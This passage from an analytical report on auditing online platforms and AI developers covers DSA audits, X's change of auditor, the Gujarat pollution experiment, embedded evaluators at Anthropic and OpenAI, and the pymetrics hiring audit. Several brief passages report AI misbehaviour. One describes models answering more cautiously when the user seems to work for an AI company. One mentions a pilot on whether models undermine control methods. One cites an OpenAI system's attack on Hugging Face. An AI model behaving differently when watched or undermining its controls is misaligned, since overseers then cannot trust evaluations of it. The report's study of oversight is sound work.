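- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor has to recommend specific measures. The platform then publishes the audit report and a second report on what it did about the recommendations. Auditors sometimes issue a disclaimer of opinion, which means they reached no conclusion on a duty.

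The first round covered 19 services (Agence Europe, *Major online platforms publish their first DSA assessment reports*, 2024). The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of these audits. The second round appeared in late November 2025 and included services that the EU had added to the list. KPMG (2026) compared the reports and noted that two of the new services, Temu and XNXX, had not published an audit by December 2025. The third round covers 2025 to 2026 and adds the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. If it follows the same calendar, its reports are due at the end of 2026.

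The overall opinion is a poor guide to how a platform behaves. In the second round, KPMG counted 19 negative opinions, one positive with comments (Snapchat) and one positive (the adult site Stripchat). A negative opinion can mean that a platform missed a minor formality or that it neglected children's safety. The conclusions on the most important duties are more useful.

The first round of audits reached mostly favourable conclusions on platforms' duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* finds that auditors largely checked procedures, such as whether the platform had documented its risks and linked each one to a remedy. For example, auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to assess the risks of a new feature before launching it. Platforms must do this if the feature could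 have a critical impact, but the auditors did not name a feature that should have been assessed. Naming one would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

Many auditors also let the platform define its own duties. Holznagel found in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY's audit of Facebook used the text of the law as its criterion and added Facebook's definition of any vague term. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. The law requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post illegal content. Facebook's definition starts at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours in the country concerned. EY didn't say whether seven was reasonable.

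The EU's detailed rules on these audits partly explain this, because they require auditors to draw on information from the platform, including its benchmarks. Holznagel reads this as allowing auditors to use the platform's metrics but not its view of what the law requires. That seems right, because otherwise a platform could pass by choosing an easy definition. Publishing the definitions is still useful, since outsiders didn't know before the audit that Facebook allowed seven violations, and the Commission can now object to the number.

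### Duties that auditors declined to judge

In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG reached none on six for TikTok. The European Commission was already investigating the platforms in these areas. EY argued that it could not be confident of any conclusion because the Commission might have evidence that contradicted EY's. The European Contact Group, an association that includes the large audit firms, advises its members to reach no conclusion in many such cases. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them.

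Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip a duty because of an investigation. If the evidence is confidential, the platform can remove it from the public version of the report. A platform's lack of cooperation might excuse the auditor, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully.

Holznagel has the better argument, because an auditor can never rule out that somebody else holds contrary evidence. An auditor can say what the available evidence shows and mention the Commission's investigation as a reason for caution, or could at least publish its test results without a final verdict. FTI Consulting did reach conclusions about X, formerly Twitter, on duties the Commission was investigating.

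The practice provides the least evidence on the points most in doubt. Investigations can also last for years. According to Albert, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and two years later was still investigating how the platform managed systemic risks.

A disclaimer alone isn't evidence of gaming, since these firms follow the same policy for many clients. A reader should treat the duty as unexamined. If a platform receives 20 positive conclusions one year, and 15 positive conclusions and five disclaimers the next, its record is less complete, but nobody has shown that its conduct got better or worse.

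### Different tests of the same duty

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors tested three duties at four platforms in the first round of audits. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the setting | Checked that users could find and change the setting | Could not establish that the setting worked throughout the period |
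| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in identifying minors, without figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | No conclusion on a closely related duty, because of an investigation |
| Allow no advertisements targeted by sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that contracts made advertisers responsible for the data they used | Tested that the platform blocked advertisements with forbidden keywords |

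In the first row, only YouTube's test could expose a setting that has no effect, though it didn't measure the size of the effect. EY audited both Facebook and YouTube, so the difference didn't come from using different firms. In the second row, Facebook's definition would count a 12-year-old who claims to be 20 as an adult.

None of the tests in the third row measured who received the advertisements. An advertiser who can't select people with diabetes might still reach them by selecting people interested in glucose monitors. Solarova and colleagues recommend creating simulated users and observing what the platform shows them. This would directly test which advertisements users receive, whatever the platform's settings and contracts.

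TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG said it lacked evidence, while the other platforms passed despite similar gaps. The comparison covers only four reports, so the pattern may reflect KPMG's caution or TikTok's record-keeping. It also uses only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may contain further tests. But if the pattern is common, auditors can help their clients by not disclosing what they couldn't check, so a report deserves more trust when it states its limits.

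Audits of other duties vary in similar ways. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares the audits of eight platforms on the duty to let influencers label paid posts. All eight platforms passed, but their auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with different degrees of rigour, which a table of the verdicts would not show.

Sample sizes also matter. Platforms must confirm that they have received a report of illegal content. EY described testing this on Facebook by inspecting "a submission" and finding that the sender got a receipt. If the platform failed to send receipts for 10% of reports, a single test would miss the problem 90% of the time. With 30 independent tests, the chance of missing it would be about 4%. Holznagel points out that researchers had already sent large numbers of reports to test platforms under an earlier German law on illegal content.

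An audit report's limitations section can narrow what a positive conclusion means. In its YouTube report, EY said it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording. Recommendation algorithms are one of the main sources of the risks a platform has to assess, so a positive conclusion on those risks covers much less than it appears to.

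Auditors also need to check whether the platform's own explanations are true. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok explained some recommendations by telling users "You commented on similar videos". It gave this reason for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who only confirmed that an explanation was present would have missed the error.

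### X replaces a critical auditor

In the first round, X was the only platform to receive negative conclusions on its systemic risk duties. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from data but didn't produce it. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. X had counted this as a way to reduce risk, but FTI thought X should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created risk.

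X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying that the Commission's investigation was still open, the meaning of the duties was uncertain, and the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired a different auditor, BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's advice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Albert reports no explanation from X for changing auditors.

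Accountants call it opinion shopping when a company changes auditors to get a more favourable conclusion. X's change of auditor fits that description, because it followed FTI's criticism and X's rejection of it. Anyone who had read the association's advice could also have predicted that BDO would withhold judgment. X could therefore foresee the benefit when it chose BDO, which makes this a stronger warning sign than an unexpected change of opinion.

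This isn't proof, because companies also change auditors over price, staffing or poor service, and some EU laws on other kinds of audit require them to change periodically. AliExpress changed auditors in the same round, though its first auditor had given no conclusion on the main systemic risk duties. X's reasons for rejecting the recommendations also have some merit, since the Commission might have demanded something different after X had rebuilt its procedures to suit FTI. But that is a better reason to wait for the Commission than to change auditors.

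The correspondence between X and the firms it considered would be better evidence. It would show opinion shopping if X asked the firms how they would treat duties under investigation and rejected those that planned to reach a conclusion. The suspicion would weaken if X had begun looking for a cheaper auditor before FTI delivered its findings. The Commission could ask for these records. It could also require any new auditor to state whether the platform has fixed each failure the previous auditor found, so that those findings are still followed up after a change of auditor.

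Albert notes that the Commission bases its penalties on its own findings. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency duties, while its investigation of X's systemic risk management continued. FTI's report may therefore still help investigators, even though X has replaced FTI.

### Whether early audits build capacity

Some of these faults are to be expected in a new practice. When the first European audits began, there was no agreed way to test a platform's effect on elections, and an overconfident auditor could have done harm. Wright and colleagues describe New York's law as creating a market for auditors and a place to experiment with methods. Even weak reports have revealed facts such as Facebook's threshold of seven violations. Holznagel thinks disagreement between auditors can help everyone work out what a vague duty means.

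If this defence is right, later rounds should be better than earlier ones, and there are some signs that they are. The European audits now cover more duties, and five of the seven platforms that had signed a code of conduct on hate speech included the code in their 2025 audits. KPMG's count shows that the large firms are willing to give negative overall opinions.

The hardest duties show less sign of improvement. *The Digital Services Act*, from EPD, a network of pro-democracy groups, compared the platforms' risk assessments from 2024 and 2025 and found no meaningful progress on threats to elections and public debate. This is indirect evidence about the audits, since the platforms write those assessments, but auditors were supposed to be pushing them to improve. In New York, the missing successor audits and reused data don't suggest that auditing was maturing quickly by late 2024.

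The capacity argument is therefore a good reason to keep the audits, though it gives little reason to trust their present conclusions. It is also weaker for mistakes that auditors can avoid without new science or years of experience, such as leaving out a sample size or taking last year's report offline.

### Warning signs in a published audit

A suspicious feature in a published audit can result from a flawed law, from poor work by the auditor or the company, or from gaming. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a reader should look for evidence that distinguishes them.

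| Warning sign | Poor law | Poor work | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no report | Companies decide whether the law applies to them | The company posted it where nobody would look | The company saw a bad result and withheld it |
| The data may come from other companies | The law allows pooling without a minimum share from each company | The auditor did not say whose data it used | The company left out its own data because they were worse |
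| The auditor used invented data | The law does not say what makes test data realistic | The data have no connection with the tool | The company had enough real data and hid them |
| Last year's report has gone | The law does not require companies to keep it | Somebody reused the web address without thinking | The company removed it to hide a decline |
| The criterion is the company's own definition | The law leaves the term vague | The auditor did not ask whether the definition was reasonable | The company loosened the definition after seeing its results |
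| The auditor gives no conclusion on an important duty | The rules do not say when an auditor may decline | The auditor had evidence but did not assess it | The company withheld evidence to prevent a conclusion |
| The conclusion is positive but there are no figures | The law does not require sample sizes or error rates | The auditor tested one case, or none | The company steered the auditor towards cases it knew would pass |
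| A new auditor follows a critical one | The law lets the company choose freely | The new auditor ignored the earlier findings | The company chose the firm because it expected a gentler report |

More than one column may apply. Whether or not X intended to game the audit, it benefited from a law that let it choose its auditor and from a professional policy of not judging duties that were under investigation. A regulator can correct the law and ask for better work without proving intent, and changing how companies choose and pay auditors would remove some of the temptation.

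Evidence for the last column usually depends on what the company knew and when. A platform's records may show when it defined "frequently", for instance, and a date after the year's figures came in would be suspicious. For the European audits, a reader can begin with the contract, which EY attached to its Facebook report. For New York, Gerchick and colleagues saved permanent copies of the reports they found, so anyone can compare a 2024 report with the one it replaced.

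## Organising cooperation without losing independence

An auditor can send black-box queries with little help from the developer, but needs a lot of help to inspect the model, read its logs or find out what the staff knew. The developer can use that help to influence the findings. How much influence it gains depends on who appoints the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who may publish, and whether anybody checks the auditor's work.

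### What developers can offer

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems from fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. All of these systems gave auditors some access to confidential information. Auditors of algorithms often have none, which Raji, Xu and colleagues consider the biggest weakness of the field. Even when a company cooperates, the data it provides can be of little use. Social scientists who arranged to study Facebook's data received it late, with parts missing and no clear guide to what it meant.

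Developers also have expertise that oversight bodies lack. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

Employees can also give early warning of problems, because they often see them before outsiders do. In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, all dismissed from OpenAI's safety staff, write that the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of a security incident. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but auditors will hear less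 from employees who fear for their jobs.

### How help can mislead an auditor

A company can influence an audit without lying. Raji and colleagues cite a study of factory audits by the accounting firm PwC, which missed several major violations. The study attributed this partly to managers screening information and interviews before they reached the auditors.

Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, helped decide which questions its auditors would ask. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, the company also funded the auditors' study, and several of its employees were co-authors, yet it advertised the result as a "third-party audit". The auditor of HireVue, another hiring-software vendor, reviewed the documents for only one of the company's assessments and didn't test its models independently. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a confidentiality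 agreement.

An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to overlook a problem, and so does one who has come to like the staff. Either motive can lead to capture, in which an overseer begins to serve the interests of the organisation it oversees or to see everything from that organisation's point of view.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on appointing and paying auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a study done with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year on prearranged dates and measured pollutants in its air and water.

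Factories that reported a payment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for these audits, but doing the work properly at a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

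1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the average audit and left a small profit.
3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks", but the visits were unannounced.
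4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with independent measurements in both groups.

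Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. Many of these were just below the limit, presumably because such a reading attracts less attention from the regulator than one far below it. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and the new system closed 50% to 70% of that gap.

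Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers surveyed both groups and found that pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. This result matters for scheduled reviews because factories in both groups knew when the auditor was coming and could have cleaned up just for the visit, but the difference was still there months later.

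Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also explain why the parts probably depend on each other. A factory can still offer a bribe on top of a higher fee. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if an auditor can still win customers by being lenient, and random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

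The more readings an auditor falsifies, the more likely a back-check is to repeat at least one of them. The chance is 20% for one falsified reading and 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, for five.

### Why accreditation is not enough

In Gujarat's old audit system, accreditation and rotation did not make up for letting factories choose and pay their auditors. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, no team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Even so, auditors wrongly reported nearly three in ten readings as passes.

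Raji and colleagues found similar problems in other kinds of audits and inspections. Car owners who can choose an inspector tend to pick a lenient one. Emissions testing stations with more chances to sell customers other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

The evidence on making companies change auditors regularly is mixed. A new auditor may notice what the previous one had stopped seeing, but also has to learn how the company works, and understanding the data of a large online platform could take months. A compromise would be to keep the audit firm and rotate the people who sign the report.

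Training has clearer benefits. In one study, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

Raji and colleagues recommend accrediting AI auditors and creating a board to oversee them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States created that board after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen failed to stop fraud at Enron, an energy company that also paid it large consulting fees. The board inspects audit firms, and one study found that its inspections raised quality partly by driving weaker firms out of the market. A similar board could stop AI auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

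New York could adapt the Gujarat system to hiring tools fairly easily, because there are many employers and the calculations are simple. The city could charge each employer a fixed fee, assign an accredited auditor at random, and have a second auditor recalculate a random fifth of the reports. Honest audits would probably cost more than current ones, as they did in Gujarat. Only a few companies develop the most advanced language models, and few auditors are qualified to assess them, so random assignment would draw from a small pool.

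### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators a permanent place in their offices, as banks sometimes do for government supervisors. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

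METR's team at Anthropic has six people. Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions.

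OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. The protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest, a way to settle disputes, and "cool off periods", which in other fields usually restrict how soon people can move between an auditor and its client.

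The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. In the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Apollo Research may also publicly explain the limits of its work.

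NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme far weaker than OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but thinks the four assessors are well chosen, and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in.

The table compares these arrangements with the White House accord, a voluntary agreement under which six companies are to hire outside auditors.

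| Choice | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of the team | Each company |
| Who pays? | METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, but Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace | Each company, if it hires in the usual way |
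| What can the auditor see? | Roughly what an employee can | Selected models, tests and documents | Whatever the company and auditor agree |
| How long does it last? | Intended to be ongoing | Six weeks | No date for finishing |
| Who may publish? | METR, after any redactions by Anthropic | Transluce, after any redactions by OpenAI, and only about released models | The dated commitments do not mention publishing the audit |

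Both non-profits have refused payment from the companies they audit. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that companies have supplied access and tokens, meaning free use of their models, but no money. An auditor that receives no fee has one less reason to please the company. However, the company can decide not to invite the auditor back, so an auditor whose work depends on access still has a reason to please it.

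### Who may publish

An auditor's right to publish its conclusions may not extend to all of its evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first report from inside Anthropic, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated purpose was to avoid helping competitors.

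METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected important findings. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it. Redactions were much less of a problem in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

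Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than giving them only to the managers whose work it reviewed, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance. Also sending the complete report to an outside oversight body would let that body check whether the redactions were justified.

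Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is reasonable when a finding would help attackers. The US accounting board similarly doesn't publish certain faults if the audit firm corrects them within 12 months. For a social standard, the eventual report should still describe the original failure. If a hiring tool rejected qualified women from January to October, a correction in November doesn't help those women.

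### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September 2026. It calls on them to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in independent auditors or evaluators. In December they agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
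- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The order of these steps is a weakness. Companies write their own standards and can hire an auditor a month before adopting them. An auditor hired in December could usefully object to a weak standard before the company adopts it, but could also help write the standard and then have to judge it.

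The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define the necessary qualifications or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap is real. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review with a firm that helped design its controls.

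### State laws and proposals

Some US states have gone further. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes new laws in Illinois, California and Virginia. The group advised legislators in Illinois and testified on the California bills, so it isn't neutral.

| State | What the law does | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, keeping records and publication | Accreditation of auditors |
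| California | Creates a public register of AI auditors, bans unregistered people from conducting AI audits, and asks a state agency to convene groups to write standards | The content of the standards |
| Virginia | Orders a study of how to license auditors | The licensing law itself, which legislators may consider in early 2027 |

The Illinois law mainly concerns catastrophic risks rather than issues like equal treatment in hiring. Its audit is also scheduled yearly, so auditors should ask for records from the whole year. California's register could exclude incompetent auditors, but Gujarat's auditors were certified too. The register will probably do more good if the state also checks a sample of the registered auditors' work.

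California will also need to define "audit" carefully. Journalists and academics have exposed serious problems without permission, and a broad definition could require them to register first. Raji and colleagues instead recommend certification that gives journalists, law firms and public interest groups better access.

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), says third-party assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But it warns that independent auditors still need tests that measure the right thing, which are notoriously hard to design. They also have to anticipate how people will use or misuse a system, and there is little agreement about which risks matter most. Careful rules on how auditors are appointed and paid won't make up for tests that measure the wrong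 thing.

### Whether permanent presence prevents gaming

A permanent auditor should make it harder for a developer to comply only at review time, because the auditor is present all year. In the earlier example, a developer could save $220,000 by meeting a standard only in the month of its review, and with a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty had to exceed $4.4 million to deter this.

Suppose an embedded auditor has a 10% chance of noticing the violation in each of those months. The chance of discovery within 11 months is 1 − 0.9^11, or about 69%, and a penalty of about $321,000 is enough. But if the developer controls access so tightly that the monthly chance is only 1%, the chance over 11 months is about 10%, and the penalty has to be about $2.1 million. An auditor's presence therefore helps much less without good access. A non-profit working at the company's invitation also has no power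 to impose the penalty.

An embedded auditor can also see how a developer prepares for a review. If engineers change a model's settings shortly before the review and change them back afterwards, the auditor may notice both changes. To hide the changes, the developer would have to keep the plan from colleagues who talk to the auditor every day. An auditor who knows the normal pace of work is also more likely to notice unusual activity.

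Only an open-ended stay has these advantages. Transluce's six weeks cover about 12% of a year, and Apollo Research's four months cover about a third. OpenAI knows the dates of both. These pilots may reveal a lot about OpenAI's tests, but a company could still behave well only while it is being assessed.

The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, partly because the arrangement at Anthropic began only in October 2026. Air pollution sites that measured every day showed none of the gap that appeared at sites measuring one day in six, which supports continuous observation. But those sites used instruments, which can't become friendly with factory managers as human auditors can. Studies that Raji and colleagues cite suggest that familiarity has drawbacks. Credit ratings were less accurate when the rating team dealt directly with the client, and frequent visits by food inspectors increased their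 expertise but also the risk of pressure and bribery.

A model may behave differently for embedded auditors. Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. An auditor using a staff account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than customers do, and should repeat some tests through an ordinary account.

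### The fear of capture and the case for access

Chiodo worries that embedded auditors will go for drinks with the staff on Friday nights and find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR was too close to Anthropic even before it moved in. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. This last point is the main flaw in Amodei's comparison with banks, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor for writing a critical report.

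However, auditors who stay outside the company may miss the problem altogether. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Some of the most serious risks can arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. The paper cites an attack by an OpenAI system on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which it says tests of the finished model could not have caught. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model. Apollo Research hopes to do more embedded work, so it has an interest in this argument, but outsiders clearly can't test a model that only the company can use.

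Special access matters less for finding harms that appear in a product's ordinary output. The US standards institute NIST regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. It began doing so after outside researchers, who had less access than NIST, published an audit showing such differences in commercial software. NIST then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

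How much closeness to a developer an auditor should accept depends on where the evidence is. An auditor can measure a hiring tool's impact ratio from records and ordinary queries, so there is little reason for the auditor to work at the vendor's offices. Auditing a model that a developer uses only internally probably requires some form of inside access.

An oversight body could limit the loss of independence by separating the people who gather evidence from those who reach the verdict. Embedded staff would interview employees, collect records and run tests, while colleagues who had never worked on site would write the conclusions. The body could pay both groups from a levy on all developers and rotate the embedded staff every year or two. It could also adopt the back-checks used in Gujarat, sending a second team unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the embedded team's tests. A developer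 that dislikes the results should not be able to end the arrangement, and preventing this would probably require a law.

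## Using joint work to establish the limits of the technology

A developer who fails an audit may reply that nobody could have passed it, and sometimes this is true. No tool can satisfy every common fairness criterion when base rates differ, and no finite number of tests can show that a chatbot never gives dangerous advice. A regulator who demands the impossible invites gaming, because developers can then comply only on paper. But a developer may also call a requirement impossible when it is merely expensive, or when nobody kept the necessary records. An oversight body can seldom tell these cases apart alone, since the developer holds the system, and it can't just take the developer's word, since the developer gains from a weaker rule. The oversight body and the developer can settle some of these disputes by testing the system together.

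### The pymetrics audit and what it left out

The hiring company pymetrics screened applicants with online games. An employer's successful staff, usually 50 to 100 people, played the games, and pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played similarly. It then calculated impact ratios on a reference group of more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their sex and race. The company promised not to release any model with a ratio below 0.8.

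In summer 2020, researchers from Northeastern University checked this promise with the company's help. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that they read the source code and the working files for seven real clients, including the full data for one of them. They kept their planned tests secret from the company. In one test, they tampered with an employer's staff data to try to get a biased model past the checks.

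The code calculated the ratios correctly and did not use race or sex as an input. Every attempt at tampering produced a model that either failed the fairness test or legitimately passed it. But the software did not stop data scientists from releasing untested models. The company relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer to prevent this.

The auditors also stated what they had not established. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule, examine combined groups such as Black women, or check the company's yearly tests on real applicants. They did not judge whether the games predict performance at work, and they couldn't confirm that the reference group resembled the people who would apply. Pymetrics promised a ratio of 0.8 only for employers who accepted the top 50% or top 30% of players, so the promise did not cover an employer who interviewed the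 top 5%.

Critics objected to pymetrics funding and co-authoring the study, and to the study's narrow scope. The auditors had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Pymetrics paid the university through a grant before the auditors delivered their findings, and the auditors could publish unfavorable results after giving the company 30 days to fix the problem. The contract is public on the lead auditor's page, *Algorithm Audits*.

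The audit's narrow scope is harder to defend. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) argue in *A Silicon Valley love triangle* that an audit of a hiring tool should also examine whether the tool's assumptions are well founded. A hiring game could treat every group alike and still reveal nothing about who would do the job well. A narrow audit is still useful if readers know its limits, but they can't learn those from the word "audit". HR Brew (2022) described three hiring-software vendors that used the term for very different checks.

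### What real applications added

The company later gave other researchers its records of 4.2 million applications, made between December 2018 and December 2022, under an agreement that the company could not edit or veto the research. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) first pooled all the applications and found that the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. They then examined each position separately. In 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

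This doesn't contradict the 2020 audit, which covered tests on a reference group before release. The people who apply for a particular job can differ from that group, as Wilson and colleagues had pointed out. They took some comfort from the company's statement that it retested models on real applicants and replaced those that failed. The later figures cast doubt on how well that worked, but they don't settle the matter, because the company may have replaced some models once a disparity appeared. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

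Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately, which will catch disparities that pooling hides. But one position will often have too little data to show that the model meets a minimum ratio of 0.8. Suppose 90 Black and 340 White applicants state their race, roughly the average for a position in these records, and the model recommends them at the overall rates. The ratio is again 0.90, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.73 to 1.12. The auditor should therefore keep adding new applicants to that position's record before declaring a pass.

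The models rejected 4% of the people who applied for ten positions from all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. A vendor could answer that these people were unsuitable for any of the jobs. Cooperation let the researchers test this claim. They asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and obtained results for 939 of the applicants. At least 52 models recommended each of them. The sample came from all applicants, not just those with ten rejections, so this is indirect evidence against the claim. No outsider could have produced it without the company's models and stored game results.

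### Group rates without a file of personal data

An employer may say it can't check how its tool treats ethnic groups because it isn't allowed to collect the data. This is a serious argument in the EU, where data protection law generally bars employers from handling data on ethnicity, religion or health without explicit consent. An applicant who fears for their chances can't give that consent freely.

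He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, describe a method that computer scientists, lawyers and staff of the job site InfoJobs designed together. It uses multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result from data that none of them can see in full. It works as follows:

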